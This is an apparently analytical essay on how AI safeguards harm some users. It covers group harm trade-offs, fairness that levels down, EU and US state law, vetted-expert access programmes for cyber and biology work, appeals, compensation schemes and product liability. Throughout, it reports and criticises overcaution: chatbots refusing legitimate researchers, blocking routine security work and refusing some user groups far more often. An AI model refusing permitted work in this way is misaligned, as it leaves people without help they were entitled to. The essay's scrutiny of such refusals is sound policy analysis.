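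A company that minimises total cases will choose the full safeguard, with 1,150 cases against 1,370 for the softer one. If it instead minimises the rate in the worst-affected group, it will choose the softer one, because that rate is 1.4%, compared with 3% under the full safeguard. By that standard, the full safeguard is worse than having none, where the rate is 2.1%. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's prevention paradox involves a similar conflict in public health, between saving the most people and saving those most at risk. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that ex ante contractualism matches people's intuitions in many such cases but perhaps not in all.

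In this example, ex ante contractualism also favours the softer safeguard. Compared with the full version, it lowers each minority user's risk by 1.6 percentage points and raises each majority user's by only 0.3. But the theory would still favour the softer safeguard if the majority numbered 95 million. The company would then accept 300,000 more cases of harm in the majority to avoid 80 in the minority, which is very hard to defend. Minimising the harm rate of the worst-affected group has the same fault.

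A stricter rule forbids any safeguard that makes a group worse off. It rules out both versions, because even the softer one raises the minority's cases from 50 to 70. Following it would prevent 20 cases in the minority but allow 700 more in the majority. Morgan-Knapp (2015) defends a rule of this kind in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, arguing that regulators should permit a useful but risky activity only if nobody can expect to end up worse off.

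Morgan-Knapp's rule is less rigid than it sounds, because regulators can also require that some of the benefits go to the people who would otherwise lose. For example, a company might pay for users turned away by its crisis filter to get quick access to a human counsellor. If that made up for their extra risk, the softer safeguard would satisfy the rule. The rule is a good reason to look for such measures, but it is too strict when none of them works.

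*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. This is a further weakness of the theory, since most people think that a family harmed by a generally useful practice has some claim to help, even if the risk was acceptable beforehand.

Finally, a company can count each group's net change and give extra weight to increases in harm. Moving from the softer safeguard to the full one avoids 300 more cases in the majority and adds 80 in the minority, a ratio of 3.75 to 1. The full version is therefore better only if the company gives an added case less than 3.75 times the weight of an avoided one. At weights from 3.75 to 35 the softer version is best, and above 35 the company should launch neither.

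This rule has the advantage that both the size of the groups and the harm to the minority affect the result. It also makes the company commit to a number that others can criticise. A weight of two or three is fairly easy to defend on grounds of security. A weight above 35 would mean letting 35 people come to harm to spare one, which is hard to justify when the harms are the same. Around 3.75, the company should admit that the choice is close and work on a better design.

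### Why equal rates are the wrong target

A company might try to avoid these choices by aiming for equal rates of harm in both groups. Of the four options in the table, the softer safeguard comes closest. Before rounding, its two rates differ by 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for the full safeguard with an exemption. A company that aimed strictly for equality would therefore choose the softer safeguard, even though the full safeguard with an exemption is better for both groups and leads to 320 fewer cases of harm.

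Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for making outcomes more equal by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, found that common methods for making AI systems fair often level down. Their example is an imagined system that predicts lung cancer but misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can reclassify some Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high risk, which catches more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. When they can't catch more cancers among Black patients without too many false alarms, they can still close the gap by missing more cancers among white patients, which helps nobody.

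Fairness software can make a group worse off without anyone intending it. Developers typically ask for the most accurate system that treats the groups equally on some measure. The way to do this with the least loss of accuracy is to change the predictions the system is least sure about in both groups, raising the measure for one and lowering it for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from two widely used fairness toolkits and found this pattern in both. They also cite a study of image recognition in which most methods increased equality by making the system miss more cases in every group. Developers may not notice, because they usually report only the gap between groups.

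The same mistake is possible with refusals. Claude Opus refused less educated foreign users about three times as often as other people, and Anthropic could have closed the gap by making it refuse everyone else more often. Few would think that fair to the fisherman, who would get no more answers than before. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that measuring gaps is useful for discovering when a system treats groups differently, but they object to choosing a system because its gap is small. They argue that making people worse off for the sake of equality shows a lack of equal concern and wastes the chance to help the disadvantaged group.

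One proposal is to set a minimum standard that every group must reach. In the example, the company could require that no more than 1.5% of any group be harmed, then choose the option with the lowest total harm among those that pass. It would choose the exemption if that were possible and otherwise the softer safeguard. The choice depends on the limit, since a limit of 3% would allow the full safeguard. The company should therefore set the limit and explain it before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could pick a limit that its preferred design already meets.

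## What law and company practice offer to people a safeguard harms

A company that sets a minimum standard for every group can drop it when it becomes inconvenient, unless someone outside the company can enforce it, and at present hardly anyone can. People harmed by an AI safeguard depend mostly on what its developer chooses to offer them. The law does more to make companies add safeguards than to make them check what those safeguards do.

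### A duty to look for the harm

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring such checks. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand, and keep reviewing the risks while the system is in use. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate, other vulnerable groups".

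Some risk may remain, but the provider has to judge it acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Judging each hazard separately could matter a great deal to a minority. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 100,000 users, the large fall in total harm might well make the overall risk acceptable. But the 100 extra cases among minority users look like a hazard of their own, which the provider would have to justify separately.

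However, Article 9 does not define "acceptable" or limit the harm to any one group. The provider is the first to judge what is acceptable, and can consider a vulnerable group without changing anything. The duty also covers only risks that better design, development or technical information could reasonably reduce, so it excludes harms that none of these could reduce, even though they pose the hardest kind of trade-off.

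None of this applies yet, because an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reported that the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into products. Software that watches for cheating during exams is high-risk, so its maker will have to consider a student whose tic looks like a glance at a neighbour's paper. A general chatbot is not normally high-risk, so Article 9 will probably not cover most false refusals even after those dates.

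The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. The operator must have a protocol to stop the chatbot producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that the law sets no rule for how operators should find out a user's age.

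From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. The law limits the report to this information, so it can't cover what happened to the users. If an operator reports 50,000 referrals, the state won't know whether people called the helpline, ignored the message or stopped confiding in anyone. A higher number the next year could result from more distress, better detection or more false alarms.

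According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would also have required regular outside audits, a published summary of their findings, and figures on how often suicidal thoughts came up, including when the chatbot had prompted them. Legislators left these requirements out of the final law. The audits might also have uncovered harm from the referrals, though the summary of the bill doesn't mention that as an aim.

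New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires crisis referrals, and reminders for adults as well as children, but it doesn't require anyone to study their effects. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes closer to requiring this. It offers companies a legal defence in certain cases if they adopt a policy that includes identifying foreseeable bad outcomes and regularly reviewing the chatbot's safety. A conscientious company would include its own crisis messages in that review. But none of these three state laws requires a company to find out whether a required safeguard is hurting people.

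### A duty to redesign

In 1998, Congress required carmakers to redesign their airbags when it ordered advanced ones. Article 9 of the EU AI Act imposes a weaker duty to redesign. Providers must first reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, then control the remaining risks and inform the organisations that use the system. A provider that could narrow a filter would therefore have trouble defending a decision to only warn that it sometimes misfires. This duty will apply only to high-risk systems.

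Companies that have redesigned chatbot safeguards have so far done so mostly voluntarily. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal, but said they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A low overall rate can hide a heavy burden on a few people. If security work made up 3% of sessions and triggered the safeguards every time, the overall rate could still be under 5%. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in early tests the system rerouted routine defensive work, such as incident response and basic forensics.

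Three months later Anthropic released narrower cybersecurity safeguards and told programmers, in *Made with Fable 5.1*, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that let people use the model to find software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. As with the biology filter, the people with the most professional need gained least, because the safeguards still redirected penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and find the weak points.

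### Exemptions for vetted experts

Since November 2026 Anthropic has offered approved experts Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards for cybersecurity or life science work. Anthropic's published test scores give some idea of what an unapproved expert loses. Mythos scored 89.6% at rediscovering known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. On a protein design test, Mythos scored 85.1% and Opus 82.6%. A researcher whose request goes to Opus probably loses at least this much, and more if Opus's own safeguards also intervene.

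OpenAI has similar schemes. In April 2026 it planned to extend its cybersecurity programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The table compares the main programmes, based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) and *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

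| Programme | Open to individuals | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Yes, on a paid plan | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | No | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | No | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Yes | Most defensive security work |
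| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | No | Biomedical research that fits the institution's mission |

In OpenAI's example of what approval changes, a user asks for a working demonstration of a published software flaw to check that a repair has worked. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses or offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. An approved user gets the demonstration. Running it against a live system requires another model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI released in May 2026 as a limited preview for people who defend critical infrastructure.

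These schemes require far more proof than NHTSA did when it took drivers at their word about needing an airbag switch. An individual applying to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without accreditation or a similar credential needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work to qualify for Red Team Access. The difference is reasonable, since someone who lies to get past a cybersecurity filter endangers other people. But it also makes the exemption easiest to get for organisations that already have compliance staff.

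Some applicants can fail for reasons unrelated to their conduct. According to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers the laws an organisation operates under and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police. The US government helps review every application for the highest tier.

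Biologists without an institution have the most trouble getting access. OpenAI requires biology applicants to prove that they belong to an organisation and have authority to apply on its behalf. The organisation must compensate OpenAI for certain third-party claims and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for the life sciences, is also for eligible institutions, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

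Several of them described that friction in 2026 on OpenAI's user forum, in the thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. A virologist in Taiwan asked whether the acidity inside infected cells changes as a virus multiplies, and the system blocked the answer. The virologist's university had no institutional account, and many researchers there pay for their own. An immunology doctoral student in the United States said they were limited in half of their work and could not apply as an individual, even though they had already shown OpenAI an ID. Another user could not get the system to proofread a finished manuscript.

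Nobody has verified these accounts, and complaints can't show how common the problem is. Neither company appears to publish how many legitimate researchers it turns away. Still, the accounts are consistent with OpenAI's rules, which leave no route for an expert with a personal subscription.

OpenAI has a reason to deal with institutions, because a university can supervise its laboratories and dismiss people who break the rules, while a photo ID shows who someone is but not what they will do with a virus. This justifies limiting the most dangerous help to institutions, but it is a poor reason to limit every individual to the access an anonymous stranger gets. The doctoral student suggested a yearly check of transcripts, grants and publications, and OpenAI could use something like it for a lower tier of access, as Anthropic does in cybersecurity. The student conceded that background checks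 would be easy for US citizens and harder for colleagues abroad.

### Appeals

Approved users still get blocked, and the company that blocked them decides whether the block was right. In an email that appears to come from Anthropic (2026), its safeguards team invited a member of the cybersecurity programme to report a suspected mistaken block through a form for staff to review. Anthropic also lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. In its standard cybersecurity notice, OpenAI suggests rewording the request or applying for trusted access. Under its biology terms, OpenAI can suspend an organisation's access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

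These routes are better than nothing, but neither they nor appeals against age checks lead to a reviewer outside the company. EU data protection law gives people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing an account needed for work might qualify, but being refused an answer to one question about cell acidity almost certainly wouldn't.

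A useful appeals process would include a reason for the block, a deadline and an independent person to decide serious cases. Companies can fairly object to giving detailed reasons, because an attacker could use them to get around the filter. An outside reviewer bound to secrecy could see those reasons instead.

### Compensation without fault: the vaccine precedent

Restoring a user's access on appeal doesn't make up for an injury. The best-known scheme for compensating people injured by something that protects most others is the US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Congress created it in 1986 because lawsuits were driving companies out of the vaccine business. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), families filed nine suits over the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s.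 Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making the vaccine, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

A tax on vaccines pays for the programme, so everyone who gets vaccinated contributes a little towards the few who are hurt. The tax is 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, or $2.25 for a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

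Claimants file against the government and don't have to show that anyone made a mistake. With some exceptions, the effects must have lasted more than six months or caused death. Winning is easier if the injury and its timing match an official table. For example, if someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of certain vaccines, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For an injury outside the table, the claimant has to show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it, using a medical theory, a logical sequence of events and plausible timing.

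By 2025 the programme had compensated roughly 12,000 people, at a cost of more than $5 billion, and had dismissed about as many claims. It also pays the legal fees of people who lose, if their claims had reasonable grounds. Manufacturers stayed in the market. Congress had wanted decisions within about eight months, but the Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that most claims took years. The $250,000 limit on compensation for pain and suffering had not changed since 1986, and by 2025 inflation had removed about two-thirds of its value. The programme also spent years on more than 5,000 claims that vaccines had caused autism, which it rejected after a series of test cases.

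About 60% of the vaccine-injury programme's awards come from settlements in which the government has not accepted that the vaccine caused the injury, so the programme works partly by paying people whose claims nobody can settle scientifically. A scheme for AI safeguards would need to tolerate at least as much doubt, and probably more, because a vaccine injury is at least a medical diagnosis, sometimes with a characteristic timing, while a person's despair after an AI refuses a request looks much like despair from any other cause.

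Some users could prove their case. If a company wrongly alerts a violent parent or sends the police to a harmless user, there is a record of the notice and of what followed. Harm from a refusal is harder to prove, but a randomised trial could help. In the chatbot example, the safeguard harmed at least 100 of the 150 minority users who came to harm with it in place. If nothing else distinguishes them, the chance that it harmed each of them is at least two in three, which meets the test of "more likely than not".

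The same method fails for smaller effects. If the safeguard had raised the minority's rate of harm from 1% to only 1.5%, there would be 75 cases, and the trial would show only that the safeguard had caused at least 25 of them, so no individual could prove a claim. A fund could pay all 75 people a third of the usual amount, but most of the 1,000 majority users who came to harm would still have no evidence either way. No company appears to have published a trial of this kind, so for now a fund would have no basis for its table of injuries.

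The argument that persuaded Congress in 1986 does not apply here either. Vaccine makers were leaving the market, but nothing suggests that AI developers are abandoning safeguards for fear of being sued over them. Fairness is a better argument, particularly where a state requires a safeguard, as California does with crisis referrals, because the state has then decided that some people should bear a risk for the sake of others.

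A compensation fund could also weaken the pressure for better designs. The court held in *Bruesewitz* that the 1986 law bars suits claiming that a manufacturer should have designed a vaccine more safely. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that this left nobody to make sure manufacturers improved their designs. Legislators could avoid this in an AI scheme by letting people who accept compensation for a harmful refusal still sue the company over its design. The company would then have less reason to agree to pay into the fund.

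### How courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits

American courts commonly judge a product's design by comparing its risks with its benefits. The injured person usually has to identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the danger. In California, the injured person can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

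The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a summary of product liability law that many courts follow, adds that judges should consider a product's overall safety, so an alternative that would have saved the claimant doesn't count if it would have created equal or greater dangers of another kind. The parents of a child killed by an airbag could not win on this test by showing that the child would have survived in a car without one. Their case would be much stronger if they could show that a two-stage inflator would have spared the child and still protected adults.

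In *Pruitt v. General Motors* (1999), a driver blamed an airbag for injuries in a low-speed collision. The jury weighed the design's risks and benefits and found for the company, and a California appeals court upheld the verdict. The driver wanted the jury to ask whether the airbag was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The court refused, because ordinary consumers have little experience of how airbags should behave. They arguably have similarly little experience of how a biology filter should behave.

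Juries can also impose conflicting requirements on manufacturers. In *Dawson v. Chrysler* (1980), a New Jersey police officer was paralysed when his car slid sideways into a steel pole. He argued that a more rigid body would have protected him, while Chrysler replied that a body that crumples is safer in most crashes. The jury awarded him about $2 million. The appeals court upheld the award but worried that the next jury might hold a carmaker liable because its car was too rigid. A safeguard that helps one group and hurts another raises the same problem, because each jury considers only the person injured in its own case.

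### What happens when a regulator leaves the choice open

A regulator can sometimes shield companies from such contradictory demands. Alexis Geier was badly hurt in 1992 when the 1987 Honda Accord she was driving hit a tree. She was wearing a seat belt, but the car had no airbag, and she sued Honda for leaving it out. The federal standard for 1987 required automatic protection in only some of each carmaker's cars, and carmakers could choose between airbags and other devices, such as automatic belts.

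In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected the suit by five votes to four. The majority found that the Department of Transportation had wanted manufacturers to introduce a mixture of devices gradually, to learn which worked best, bring costs down and avoid a public backlash. The department also knew that airbags endangered people sitting out of position, usually children. A rule requiring airbags in every 1987 car would have defeated that plan. The dissenters thought the standard was only a minimum, and that the court had given too much weight to aims the department never wrote into the regulation. They could also point to the car safety law, under which meeting a federal standard does not exempt a company from liability.

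The court has since read *Geier* narrowly. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the standard let carmakers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for some rear seats. The court held that a family whose relative had died wearing a lap belt could still sue, because regulators had left the choice open mainly to limit costs, not to preserve a mix of belts.

AI developers can't currently rely on *Geier*, because no federal agency has written a comparable safety standard for chatbots. California's law adds to duties under other laws rather than replacing them, so an operator that sends the required crisis message could still be sued if the message is badly worded. If a federal regulator one day let companies choose between, say, crisis messages and a transfer to a human counsellor, the strength of a company's defence would depend on why the regulator allowed the choice. The defence would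 be good if the regulator had wanted to compare the two options, and weak if it had merely failed to decide. The regulator should therefore write down its reasons and, if it wants to learn from the comparison, collect the results.

A new EU directive on product liability may make Europe a better place to sue. It expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Claimants can seek damages for medically recognised psychological harm, and courts have to consider the needs of the group a product is meant for. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a judge can presume that a product was defective or caused the damage, provided the claimant shows this is likely. These rules could help a patient injured by a crisis filter, but a biologist who only lost time because of a refusal would still not qualify.

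### Why lawsuits favour stricter safeguards

There seems to be no reported court decision about an injury caused by an AI safeguard. Lawsuits over missing safeguards are more common. The mother of the 14-year-old Character.AI user mentioned earlier sued the company, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the main claims go ahead, treating the app as a product for claims about its design. The companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, have asked a California court to make OpenAI end conversations automatically when users discuss self-harm or suicide methods. Such an order might save some teenagers, but it would also cut off other people while they are confiding in the chatbot.

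A person harmed by such a cut-off would face several obstacles to a legal claim. The law generally doesn't oblige anyone to help a stranger, and a company would describe its refusal as a decision not to help. Product liability seldom covers financial losses, such as a researcher's loss of a month's work, and the terms of service probably limit any contract claim. Federal law also protects online services that in good faith block material they consider objectionable, though whether this covers a chatbot's refusal is unsettled.

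Even a serious and well-documented mistake may not be worth suing over. The New York Times reported in 2022 that a father in San Francisco had photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's automated system flagged the pictures as child abuse, the company closed his account, and the police investigated him. They cleared him, but Google would not restore the account. He considered suing but decided against it because of the cost.

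This imbalance gives developers a financial reason to be too strict. In an invented example, a tighter filter would prevent ten deaths and cause twelve others. Families sue over one in five of the deaths the filter would have prevented, but over only one in a hundred of the deaths it causes, and each suit costs the company $5 million. On average, the tighter filter would save the company $10 million in lawsuits and add $600,000 in new ones, although two more people would die.

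Commercial pressure works the other way and has so far done more than the law to reduce false refusals. Anthropic narrowed its biology filter within about two months of launch and invited users to keep sending feedback. Drug companies and security firms spend a lot on AI and can threaten to go elsewhere. The virologist in Taiwan can at least switch to another chatbot. But a person in crisis who closes the app after a refusal brings the company little revenue and may never tell anyone why they left.
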